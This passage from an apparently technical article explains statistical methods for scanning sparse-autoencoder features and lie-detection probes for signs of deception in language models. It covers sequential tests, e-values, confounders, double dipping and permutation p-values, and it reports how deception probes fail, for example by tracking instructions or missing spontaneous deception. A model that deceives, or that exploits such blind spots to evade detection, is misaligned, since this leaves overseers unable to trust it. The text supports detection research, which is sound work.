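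The stepup version ranks the statistics after every observation and stops to decide as soon as the m-th largest reaches B_{r+m}, for any m, even if the larger ones are below their own boundaries. It then rejects the hypotheses with the m largest statistics, using the largest such m. It accepts hypotheses in the same way, starting from the smallest statistics. In the first run, the statistics for streams 1 and 2 are both 1.62 after six observations, which is below 1.93 but above 1.53, so a stepup rule with the same boundaries would reject both hypotheses one observation earlier. But as with fixed samples, the stepup rule needs stricter boundaries.

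### What the guarantee assumes

In every stream, if the null is true, the chance that the statistic reaches each upper boundary B_w before it falls to A_1 must be at most α_w. This condition replaces the requirement that p-values be valid. The earlier proofs then need almost no change beyond counting the true nulls whose statistics reach a given boundary instead of those with small p-values. Bartroff can therefore use the fixed-sample critical values, with Romano and Shaikh's divisors for every procedure except k-FWER stepdown.

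The theorems hold for any dependence between the streams. The streams can be independent, strongly correlated or identical, as when a team tests several hypotheses on one dataset. Observations within a stream can also depend on one another, but only if the boundaries account for this. The condition on B_w must hold for the data and sampling rule the team actually uses.

A team can also choose to stop early only to reject null hypotheses. It sets a maximum number of observations, ignores the lower boundaries, and flags only the features that reach their upper boundaries by the end. The chance that a true null's statistic reaches B_w at any look up to the maximum must be at most α_w. Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's corrections provide boundaries that meet this requirement for normally distributed data. Bartroff recommends these versions when the sample size is limited or there is no good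 reason to choose a particular rate of missed effects. Both conditions often hold in a feature scan, which also rarely has a precise alternative hypothesis for setting the lower boundaries.

### The sequential probability ratio test

The full procedure has simple formulas for its boundaries when each stream uses a sequential probability ratio test. Abraham Wald developed this test during the Second World War and first described it in a restricted report in 1943.

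The test requires two fully specified distributions, h under the null and g under the alternative. After each observation x, it adds log(g(x)/h(x)) to a running sum, which is the logarithm of how much likelier the data are under g than under h. It rejects the null when the sum reaches B and accepts it when the sum falls to A. For error rates α and β, where β is the chance of missing a real effect, Wald's approximate boundaries are

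A = log(β/(1 − α)) and B = log((1 − β)/α).

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the test rejects when the data are 16 times as likely under the alternative as under the null. The probability of reaching that point under the null is at most 1/16 of its probability under the alternative. With a power of 1 − β = 0.8, that limit is 0.8/16 = 0.05. In the three-stream example, the steps of 0.41 are log(0.6/0.4), so each stream tests whether ones have a probability of 0.4 or 0.6.

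For many streams, Bartroff derives

B_w = log[(1 − α_1 − β_1(1 − α_w)) / (α_w(1 − α_1))] − ρ,

where β_1 is the strictest of the limits on missed effects. The constant ρ is 0 in Wald's original version, or 0.583 to allow for continuous data overshooting the boundary. When α_1 and β_1 are small, this is close to log(1/α_w) − ρ. With Holm's values and ρ = 0, the first flag among 32,768 features needs a likelihood ratio of about 655,000. With the k-FWER values for k = 50, it needs about 13,100. These boundaries are approximate, so the true error rates can slightly exceed their limits, but the excess vanishes as the limits shrink.

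These formulas rarely apply to feature scans, because the team knows neither distribution. A feature is typically zero on most prompts and has an irregular spread of positive values on the rest. Bartroff also describes sequential t-tests, which don't require a known variance but still assume normally distributed data.

### How much sampling the procedures save

Bartroff simulated 500 and 1,000 normally distributed streams, with a correlation of 0.95 between every pair, and ran each setting 10,000 times. Successive observations were independent, with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 0 under the null or 1 under the alternative. Bartroff chose sample sizes for the fixed-sample procedures so that they missed real effects about as often as the better of the two sequential procedures. The table shows the average number of observations per stream at α = 0.05, with γ = 0.1 for the FDP.

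| Streams (true nulls) | Guarantee | Sequential stepdown | Sequential stepup | Fixed stepdown | Fixed stepup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (100) | FDP | 63.6 | 54.2 | 136 | 120 |
| 500 (400) | FDP | 57.0 | 46.0 | 134 | 131 |
| 1,000 (750) | FDP | 63.2 | 49.7 | 136 | 129 |
| 500 (100) | k-FWER, k = 25 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 75 | 97 |
| 500 (400) | k-FWER, k = 25 | 32.1 | 38.2 | 80 | 89 |
| 1,000 (750) | k-FWER, k = 50 | 33.3 | 39.9 | 82 | 92 |

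The sequential procedures needed 50% to 65% fewer observations for FDP control and 49% to 60% fewer for k-FWER control. Stepup was slightly but consistently better for FDP control, and stepdown for k-FWER control. Stepdown was also better for k-FWER control with fixed samples.

All the procedures were much stricter than necessary. With 500 streams and 100 true nulls, the FDP exceeded 0.1 in only 0.7% and 0.8% of runs of the sequential procedures, although the guaranteed limit is 5%. To check whether the savings came from a difference in strictness, Bartroff adjusted the fixed-sample procedures until both error rates matched those of the sequential procedures. The adjusted procedures still needed 129 and 110 observations. In a separate simulation of k-FWER control, with sequential t-tests and a correlation of only 0.05, the savings were about the same.

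These figures probably overstate what a feature scan would save. Between 20% and 80% of the simulated streams had a real effect, whereas most features in a dictionary have nothing to do with deception. A version that stops early only to reject would keep testing those unrelated features to the end. More importantly, the figures are averages per stream. One run of the model on a prompt yields the activations of all 32,768 features at once, so dropping a decided feature saves no model runs, and the number of prompts depends on the feature that takes longest to decide.

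Stopping early saves computation when each candidate needs its own runs, as in causal tests that switch off one feature at a time. In their study of discovery scores, Guo and colleagues cite a sequential method for evaluating such causal claims.

For an ordinary scan, the main benefit is that the team can act on some flags before all the data are in. The team never has to withdraw a flag, so the number of spurious flags can't fall as more data arrive. If the chance of reaching k spurious flags by the end is at most α, the chance of having reached k at any earlier point is also at most α.

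### E-values and e-processes

A team may not know how many batches it will get, or may want to decide after each one whether to collect another. E-values are designed for these situations. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. It is like the money a gambler ends up with after starting with one dollar and betting against the null at fair odds, so a large value is evidence that the null is false. An e-process tracks the gambler's money over time. By definition, its value is an e-value whenever the team stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the data seen so far.

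For a scan, suppose the prompts arrive in independent pairs, each with one deceptive and one honest prompt drawn independently. For each feature, let Y = 1 if it is more active on the deceptive prompt, −1 if it is more active on the honest one, and 0 if there is a tie. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it by 1 + Y/2 after every pair:

M_n = (1 + Y_1/2)(1 + Y_2/2) … (1 + Y_n/2).

A win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the feature has the same distribution on both kinds of prompt, wins and losses are equally likely. The average multiplier is then 1, so M_n is an e-process. (Each feature gets its own capital, and the features can be related in any way.)

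Under the null, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). Suppose the team stops the first time the process reaches 1/α, or at a fixed final pair if it hasn't by then. The value at that point averages at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it is 1/α or more with probability at most α. This bound does not depend on which pair is final, so it holds for an unlimited number of pairs. The team can therefore check the process after every pair without correcting for repeated checks, and 1 divided by the largest value so far is always a valid p-value.

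The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process. A team that rejects when the ratio reaches 1/α gets an exact guarantee without needing a lower boundary, but the upper boundary is slightly higher than Wald's.

The drawback is lower power. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) notes that p-values often detect more when their assumptions are true. Converting p-values to e-values does not help much either. One conversion in the paper, p^(−1/2) − 1, turns a p-value of one in a million into an e-value of only 999.

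### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas also introduced e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least s/(qk), and flags the features with the k largest e-values. This is equivalent to running Benjamini–Hochberg on the reciprocals of the e-values. It controls the FDR at q under arbitrary dependence, without dividing q by 10.97 as the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure does for 32,768 features.

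*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) sketches the short proof. Suppose the procedure flags R features. Each spurious flag contributes 1/R to the FDP. Its e-value E_i is at least s/(qR), so 1/R is at most qE_i/s. The FDP is therefore at most q/s times the sum of the e-values of all the true nulls. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most qs₀/s. The proof needs no assumption about how the features depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

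At q = 0.1, a feature needs an e-value of 327,680 to be flagged alone, but only 3,277 to be flagged as one of 100. With the paired prompts, a feature that is more active on the deceptive prompt 80% of the time typically takes about 68 pairs to reach the higher threshold and 44 to reach the lower one. Features that rarely fire need many more pairs, because ties leave the capital unchanged. A feature that fires in only one pair out of fifty needs about 1,600 pairs to be flagged alone, even if it is more active on the deceptive prompt every time it fires.

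*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the FDR of e-BH is often far below the target in practice, which reduces its power. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, give a version that never flags fewer hypotheses than e-BH. With e-values of 60, 39 and 11 and q = 0.05, e-BH has thresholds of 60, 30 and 20 and flags two hypotheses, while their version flags all three. (Xu and colleagues count only one for e-BH, apparently by mistake.) Their algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of hypotheses, or about 3.5×10¹³ steps for the running example.

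Like Benjamini–Hochberg, e-BH controls the FDR and not the FDP of a single list. For FDP control at (0.1, 0.05), the team has to run it at q = 0.005, which raises every threshold twentyfold. Controlling the FDP through the FDR was clearly worse than direct control with p-values, but it is often better with e-values because e-BH needs no harmonic-sum correction. The 100th feature needs an e-value of 65,536 under e-BH, compared with about 365,000 if the team inverts its e-values and uses the FDP stepdown procedure with the divisor 6.14. The direct method has the lower threshold only for the first flag.

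### Tokens and templates are not separate observations

Bartroff's procedures and e-BH both allow any dependence between features. Neither corrects for the mistake of treating related observations of one feature as independent, which is easy to make with text.

A text of 100 tokens yields 100 activations per feature, but they are far from independent. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the 500 tokens before a given token can explain up to 80% of the variance in a model's activations at that token. Sparse autoencoders don't remove this dependence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after a feature fires, the signal along its direction fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

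Even a weak correlation between tokens in the same text can produce many false positives. Suppose a feature is unrelated to the concept, and its activations on any two tokens of a text have a correlation of 0.1. With 100 tokens per text, the variance of the average is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be with independent tokens. A test that assumes independence therefore uses a standard error 3.3 times too small, and at the 5% level it flags the feature about 55% of the time. This error is present at the first look, so correcting for repeated looks doesn't remove it.

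The remedy is to use one number per text, such as the feature's average or highest activation. This may lose less information than it seems to. The method in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level properties, such as a speaker's intent, stay roughly constant within a text. If deception is such a property, even a long text provides only one observation of it.

Prompts from one template have the same problem. Suppose the deceptive version of a template contains a word that an unrelated feature responds to, and the team fills in the template twenty times. The feature wins all twenty pairs, and its capital grows to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. In another template, the word might appear in the honest version instead, and the capital would fall almost to zero. The average over the two cases is about 1,660 instead of 1, so the result is not an e-value.

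E-values offer a convenient fix for this. Wang and Ramdas note that averaging e-values is always valid, whereas multiplying them requires each new one to have an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. The team can therefore average the twenty multipliers within a template, then multiply these averages across independently chosen templates. In the example, the whole template multiplies the feature's e-value by 1.5. Bartroff's framework can also treat a template as one observation, because it allows an observation to be a group of measurements, but the team must then find boundaries that are valid for such groups.

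### Prompts written in response to earlier activations

Red-teamers often look at which features fired and write new prompts to explore them. Suppose an unrelated feature fires on the phrase "the keys", and an early deceptive prompt happens to contain it. If someone then writes more deceptive prompts like that one, the feature may win 60% of the later pairs instead of 50%. The average multiplier rises from 1 to 1.1, and after 50 pairs the average capital is about 117. Neither Bartroff's boundaries nor e-BH protects against this, because the feature is more active on the deceptive prompts in this sample, even though it is unrelated to deception in the population the team meant to study.

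Some adaptive choices are harmless. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) allows the choice of the next input to depend on everything seen so far, as long as the response to a given input does not depend on the past. In a scan, where the input could be a topic, the team could decide after each batch which topic to sample more heavily, provided it draws the prompts at random from pools it fixed in advance and the null holds within each pool.

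A team that wants to write prompts freely can assign the label at random. It writes a scenario, then tosses a coin to decide whether to instruct the model to lie or tell the truth. If the instruction doesn't affect a feature's activation, the activation carries no information about the toss, and a bet on the toss is fair no matter how the team chose the scenario. The null hypothesis is then that the instruction has no effect on the feature, so a flagged feature may be responding only to the wording of the instruction.

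### Models that change and features that run ahead

If a team updates the model halfway through a scan, the two halves test different hypotheses. An e-process stays valid if the null is that the feature is unrelated to deception in both versions, because each bet is then fair when the team makes it. But a flag is then evidence only that the feature is related to deception in at least one version, and doesn't show which. Retraining the dictionary is worse, because feature 123 in the new dictionary may be unrelated to feature 123 in the old one. The team then has to start again, with prompts it did not use to choose the new features.

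The e-BH procedure can also fail, less obviously, when one feature's data reveal another's next result. Wang and colleagues give an example with two streams of fair coin tosses, in which the second stream shows each toss of the first one step early. A team bets on heads in the first stream, multiplying its capital by 1.5 after heads or 0.5 after tails, as above. After the first toss, it checks the second stream and continues only if the next toss will be heads. The four equally likely outcomes are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the stopped value is not an e-value.

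The same thing can happen in a scan if a team has processed one layer on 200 prompts and another on only the first 100. The first layer's results contain information about the prompts not yet processed for the second. If the team uses those results to decide when to stop, the FDR can exceed its target by a factor of up to 10.97, the harmonic sum. Processing every feature on a prompt before looking at any results avoids the problem.

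If that is impossible, the team can replace each e-process with the square root of its largest value so far, minus 1. Wang and colleagues describe this and similar adjustments, which keep e-BH valid whatever other information the team used to decide when to stop. These adjustments greatly weaken the evidence. With the square root, a process that has reached 327,680 counts for only about 571. Bartroff's procedures need no such adjustment, because their proofs use only the probability that a stream ever reaches its boundary, which does not depend on what the team knows when it stops.

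## Are the p-values valid for learned features and probes?

Every guarantee so far assumes that each feature's p-value or e-value is valid. With learned features, the way a team collects or analyses its data can break that assumption. A p-value can also be valid for a null hypothesis that has little to do with deception.

### A correct flag with the wrong name

Suppose a team compares 2,000 honest answers of 100 tokens each with 2,000 deceptive answers of 150 tokens each. The deceptive answers are longer because lies tend to come with a cover story. A feature for the word "however" fires on 0.2% of tokens in both groups. If the team records whether each feature fires anywhere in an answer, it fires in 18% of the honest answers and 26% of the deceptive ones. The expected difference is about six standard errors, which gives a p-value near 2×10⁻⁹, well below Holm's first threshold of 1.5×10⁻⁶.

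The flag is correct because the null hypothesis, that the feature is equally active in both groups, is false. If 10,000 features behave like this, the team will flag thousands of them with a false discovery proportion of zero, and may call them all deception features.

Averaging over tokens would remove this effect, but not the effect of features that respond to late positions in a text. A more general remedy is to shuffle labels only among answers of similar length. The null hypothesis is then that the feature is unrelated to the label among answers of equal length, which is true of the "however" feature. But a team can only do this for confounders it has thought of.

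Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often a scan for reasoning features finds ones that respond only to superficial cues. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they compared 64-token pieces of reasoning text and general web text, and kept the 100 features whose activations had the largest standardised differences. They then inserted a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens into the web text. This raised the average activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, by at least 0.2 standard deviations. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning text so that the feature did not activate. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

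The standard was strict enough that a feature that tracks reasoning in most texts could still fail, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning may be spread over many features.

They suggest that sparsity itself biases the autoencoder towards cues. In their simplified model, a reasoning text combines a fixed cue with a component that varies over many directions, and the penalty on active features removes coordinates below a cut-off. If both parts are equally strong and the cut-off is a tenth of the cue's strength, the autoencoder keeps 81% of the cue's squared length. It keeps at most 48% of the other component's squared length if that component is spread over 100 directions, and at most 0.3% if over 900. Deception also takes many forms, so the same problem may arise for it.

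### Probes that follow the instructions

Lie-detection probes can also learn the wrong concept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as characters such as a conspiracy theorist, so the system prompt that sets the character predicts the label perfectly. To remove this clue, they placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it.

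The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random true answer as more honest than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
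| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, some with an instruction to answer falsely (von Klinski and colleagues' own probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

With a few hundred answers and separate prompts, any of these probes would have a tiny p-value, but two of them do worse than chance when the prompts are the same. The probe trained on answers to the same prompt handles that change well, but another confounder remains. In the formatting test, it almost always rates the obedient false answer as more honest.

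Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to break exactly this correlation, which makes the perfect score in the last row less impressive. They expect that more confounders remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their confounder tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends varying the wording independently of the operation a feature supposedly represents. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this for reasoning features by removing the verbal cues while keeping the reasoning, and then doing the reverse. With the cues removed, a backtracking feature from an autoencoder trained on whole chunks of text still detected 66% of passages, while features from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. A team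 could test deception features the same way, using lies in plain wording and honest text full of suspicious phrases.

### Association is not use

Even a feature that tracks deception in every setting may play no part in producing it. In their October 2026 study of discovery scores, Guo and colleagues ask whether data on a model's activations and outputs can show what would happen if someone changed a feature. They define the attribution of an intervention as its first-order effect on the output:

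α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

Here H is the activation, F(H) is an output such as the log-probability of the answer, ∇F(H) is its gradient, and Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to H.

They prove that observation alone generally can't determine this effect. If activations on natural prompts never vary in some direction, a term that changes only along that direction can be added to F without changing the outputs on those prompts, the correlations, the p-values or the probe coefficients. But the added term can make the effect of pushing the activation in that direction any number. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the observed activations varied in at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, lay outside those directions.

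A probe can go wrong when two features always have the same value but the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first then gives a slope of 1, even though changing the first alone has no effect. Guo and colleagues call this an omitted-variable term, one of three parts of the gap between the effect a linear probe implies and the attribution. Another part arises because the slope across prompts can differ from the model's local sensitivity. The third arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together, as they can when someone switches a feature off.

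The experiments covered four model-dictionary pairs and eleven tasks, including naming capitals and simple arithmetic. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. For the selected features, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the probe coefficient. When they switched off features one at a time, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe's figure is low partly because it read only the final token, so it predicted zero effect for features that fire elsewhere, and the study counted those predictions as wrong.

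The choice of feature also depended on the method. Attribution picked the feature with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 cases, the discovery statistic in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. However, when the researchers steered with five times a feature's maximum activation, the first-order prediction was no longer accurate for most features. On one of the four models, sets of features chosen by the discovery statistic had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by attribution. None of the tasks involved deception.

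A feature that the model doesn't use can still warn of deception, as long as the two remain associated in deployment. But a team that wants to suppress deception by changing the feature has to test whether the change works. Computing the attribution takes one backward pass per prompt, so it adds little compute to a scan.

### Rejecting every null is not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) examines what passing a test proves about a scientific claim. In its simplest example, from physics, researchers who simplify a dynamical system usually require the simplified variables to predict their own future values. Mapping every state to zero meets this requirement perfectly, and it passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second test, which checked whether the simplified variables preserve chosen observables, rejected it on all 129.

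Comparisons between neural networks have a similar problem. Randomly rotating the proposed mapping between two networks does not change linear CKA, a popular similarity score. Criteria that included this score accepted 12 of 20 meaningless mappings between language-model layers. All 20 failed a test that perturbed one network and checked whether the mapping carried the effect to the other.

With sparse autoencoders, the usual test did reject all 16 null features the researchers tried, including random directions and nearly dead features. They trained the autoencoders on four layers of small Pythia models and linked each feature to the next token most over-represented when it fires. They accepted a feature if that token was more than four times as common as usual.

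They then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and removed each feature's contribution on separate data. They counted a feature as supported if removing it harmed predictions of its own token more than other predictions, by at least 1.96 standard errors. Of the 405 features they could evaluate, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. Chance would explain about ten of the roughly 180 that passed. Enrichment is therefore evidence of a feature's role, but more than half of the accepted features had no support for the role their label suggested.

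That does not show those features lack the role. When the researchers instead switched features on where they are normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. They also checked the removal test on directions that should affect the token by construction. It detected 90% of them in the smaller model, but it often showed the wrong relative effect in the larger model, so a negative result there is weak evidence that a feature lacks the role.

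Other interventions have given clearer support. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used the model's weights to predict which token a feature promotes, then removed the feature. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, this changed the token's score more than removing a matched feature did. But each feature was tested on the prompt where it was most active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against relying on such examples. It estimates from a graph in a 2024 report that Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is about the bridge in less than 10% of the cases where it fires. A deception label based on the strongest examples could be just as unreliable.

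### Using the same examples twice

The p-values in the examples above can be valid even when the labels are wrong, but reusing training data for testing makes p-values invalid. For example, a linear probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate 500 prompts perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Treated as a test result, that perfect score would have a p-value of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, but the probe would be right only half the time on new prompts.

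Choosing a layer on the test prompts is a milder form of the same mistake. If ten useless probes gave independent results, the best one would have a p-value of 0.05 or less 40% of the time. The team can either choose the layer on separate prompts, as von Klinski and colleagues did for most of their probes, or test all ten probes and count them as ten hypotheses.

A team makes this mistake with features if it ranks all 32,768 features, keeps the 100 with the largest differences, and then tests those 100 on the same prompts as if they were the only ones. If no feature is related to deception, about 16 will have p-values below 0.0005, Holm's first threshold for 100 tests. Holm's threshold rises slightly with each flag, so the procedure will flag about 20. Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.1 will flag all 100.

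*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". In its example, a drug or other manipulation has no overall effect on a group of neurons. The researchers then divide the neurons by baseline activity and find a significant effect, because they used the baseline data both to form the groups and to measure the change. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* adds that researchers often alternate between preliminary plots and tests for months, until they lose track of which came first. In a feature scan, this back-and-forth could include choosing which prompts to drop, which tokens to average, and what counts as deception.

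Sample splitting fixes all of these problems. The team makes its choices on one part of the data and computes p-values on another. Chance patterns in the test prompts can't have influenced the choices, so the p-values are valid for whatever shortlist results. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its data to train the dictionary, 20% to label features and 20% to test interventions. *Beyond Token Scale* fixed both its features and their detection cut-offs before looking at the test data. The team can't revise its shortlist after seeing the test results and then reuse the same test data.

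Splitting the prompts in half loses almost no power with a shortlist of 100 features and gains power with a shortlist of ten, provided the relevant features make the shortlist. In a scan of all 32,768 features, Holm's first threshold requires a z-score of 4.81. With a shortlist of 100, it requires only 3.48, but using half the prompts shrinks z-scores by a factor of √2, so a feature needs an effect that would give a z-score of 4.92 on all the prompts. With a shortlist of ten, the equivalent z-score is 3.97.

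### P-values near one in ten million

The stepdown procedure for the FDP, corrected for arbitrary dependence, starts with a threshold of 2.5×10⁻⁷. *Fast Approximation of Small p-values in Permutation Tests by Partitioning the Permutations* (2016) notes that stepup and stepdown procedures both depend on first computing small p-values. A method for computing p-values can be accurate near 0.05 and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand near 2.5×10⁻⁷.

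If b of B random shuffles of the labels give a statistic at least as large as the original, the valid p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Many programs instead report b/B, which can be zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that if the null is true, the original statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, so b/B is zero with probability 1/(B + 1). With 1,000 shuffles and 30,000 unrelated genes, about 30 genes get a p-value of zero, and those survive any correction. In a dictionary of 32,768 unrelated features, about 33 would. Even with a million shuffles, using b/B for that dictionary raises the bound on the error rate of Bonferroni's correction from 5% to 6.6%.

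The valid formula never gives a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so reaching 2.5×10⁻⁷ takes the four million shuffles mentioned earlier. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which such p-values are exact, chiefly exchangeability under the null.

Even unlimited shuffling can't give a rare feature a very small p-value. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are deceptive and a feature fires on 15 of the 1,000. The strongest possible result is that all 15 are deceptive, which happens in about one shuffle in 36,000, so the p-value can't be lower than that. A feature has to fire on at least 20 prompts before it can pass Holm's first threshold in a one-sided test.

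Fitting a curve to the largest shuffled statistics and extrapolating can save computation. The usual choice, the generalised Pareto distribution, can have an upper limit, and any statistic beyond it gets a p-value of zero again. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) forces the limit to lie above the observed statistic. Peschel and colleagues chose the safety margin partly through simulations, after a simpler version gave slightly low p-values in some cases. The resulting p-values are approximate and not guaranteed to be valid, and for a rare feature the smooth curve may give a p-value smaller than any that shuffling could produce. A team that only needs FWER or k-FWER control can avoid extrapolation with the permutation version of Romano and Wolf's procedure.

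Formulas based on the normal or Student's t distribution are fast but depend on assumptions about the tail. In *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap…*, Fan, Hall and Yao give the example of a t-statistic of 6.7 from six observations, for which the t distribution gives a p-value of 0.1% and the normal distribution gives 2×10⁻¹¹. They prove that both approximations remain accurate in general only if the logarithm of the number of tests grows more slowly than the cube root of the sample size. For the bootstrap, the limit is the square root of the sample size.

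The main problem is skewness. For a test of a single average, Fan and colleagues show that the true chance of exceeding x is roughly the normal value multiplied by

exp(−κx³ / (3√n)),

where κ is the skewness and n the sample size. The chance of falling below −x has the opposite sign in the exponent. With a skewness of 2 and 1,000 prompts, a two-sided test at Holm's first threshold makes about five times as many errors as it should. With 10,000 prompts, it makes about 1.3 times as many.

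If two equally large groups have the same distribution, the skewness cancels out in their difference, but it doesn't cancel in unequal groups, such as the 61 failures and 239 successes in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scan of GPT-2. Suppose an unrelated feature fires on 25 of those 300 prompts, always with the same strength. The probability that all 25 fall in the larger group is 0.26%. When this happens, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 3×10⁻⁷, because the smaller group shows no variation and adds nothing to the standard error. If 1,000 unrelated features fire this often, two or three will pass Holm's threshold this way. In two groups of 150, Welch's p-value for the same pattern would be about ten times too large, which errs on the safe side. A team should therefore balance its groups and confirm its flags with a permutation test.

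### Which null model?

Shuffling labels tests only whether a feature is related to the label at all. Researchers also use other null models that keep some of the structure shuffling destroys.

| Null model | What is random | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The label of each prompt | Is the feature related to the label? |
| Control task | An arbitrary label for each word, the same wherever the word occurs | Would the probe learn any labels this well? |
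| Random dictionary | The features' directions, or what makes them fire | Did training the autoencoder matter? |
| Random model | The language model's weights | Did training the language model matter? |

(Knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features, are a further option that belongs with the experiments on real dictionaries.)

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which each word is given an arbitrary label. A probe can do well on a control task by memorising each word's label, whereas it can't predict shuffled labels on new prompts. If it does about as well on the control task as on the real one, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model represents. A team could adapt this to deception by giving each topic an arbitrary label and repeating the scan.

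*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features, the partly random ones scored 0.87 and the trained one 0.90 on how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively, for detecting concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts.

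The strongest baseline was only partly random. Its directions started at random, but training could move them until their cosine with the starting point fell to 0.8, so up to 36% of their squared length could come from training. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained dictionary. But in one comparison, detecting concepts with a single feature had an accuracy of 0.70 for both the fixed directions and the trained dictionary.

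Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. In many settings, dictionaries for these untrained models had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores to dictionaries for trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the good concept-detection results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. Multiple-testing procedures don't control this kind of chance. If deceptive and honest prompts have different average activations, almost any random direction picks up part of the difference, so its null hypothesis is false and new prompts will confirm the relationship. A scan of a random dictionary could therefore produce many correct flags. To claim that training isolated a deception feature, a team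 should show that its best features separate the prompts better than the best features from a random dictionary of the same size.

### From constructed prompts to deployment

A p-value is valid for the population of prompts the team sampled from. Most labelled examples of deception come from constructed prompts, such as an instruction to lie. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, found that published deception probes often raised false alarms on harmless text that resembles deception, including sarcasm, games in which only wrong answers count, and requests to translate or rehearse a deceptive line.

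The opposite error, missing deception that nobody asked for, would be more dangerous. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on spontaneous and instructed deception and tested each probe on the other kind. It also found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it. Von Klinski and colleagues used false answers that the models generated themselves, but their conversations had only one turn, and models may drift into a different character over a long conversation. To make claims about deployment, a team needs test prompts from deployment, or at least from a source that was not used to design the scan.

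### What a multiplicity correction can repair

A multiplicity correction accounts for chance across the hypotheses the team counted. The team can also correct for a known error in its p-values. If a null p-value can be at or below u with probability as high as 5u, the team can multiply all its p-values by five and use any of the procedures as before. It can't do this for choices it made while exploring the data, because nobody knows the right factor.

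Using more prompts reduces the role of chance but makes confounding worse, because trivial differences between the two sets of prompts can then produce flags more easily. Suppose a difference in length or style shifts a feature's average activation by 0.05 standard deviations. With 1,000 prompts per group, the expected z-score is 1.1, and the scan almost never flags the feature. With 20,000 per group, the expected z-score is 5.0, which passes Holm's first threshold.

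## Can a team choose its flags after seeing the results?

A stepwise procedure guarantees an error rate only for the list produced by a rule the team fixed in advance. Most teams change that list before reporting it. They read the descriptions of the flagged features, keep only those that look dangerous, and perhaps add one that just missed its threshold. The guarantee may not hold for the new list.

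### What selection does to a guarantee

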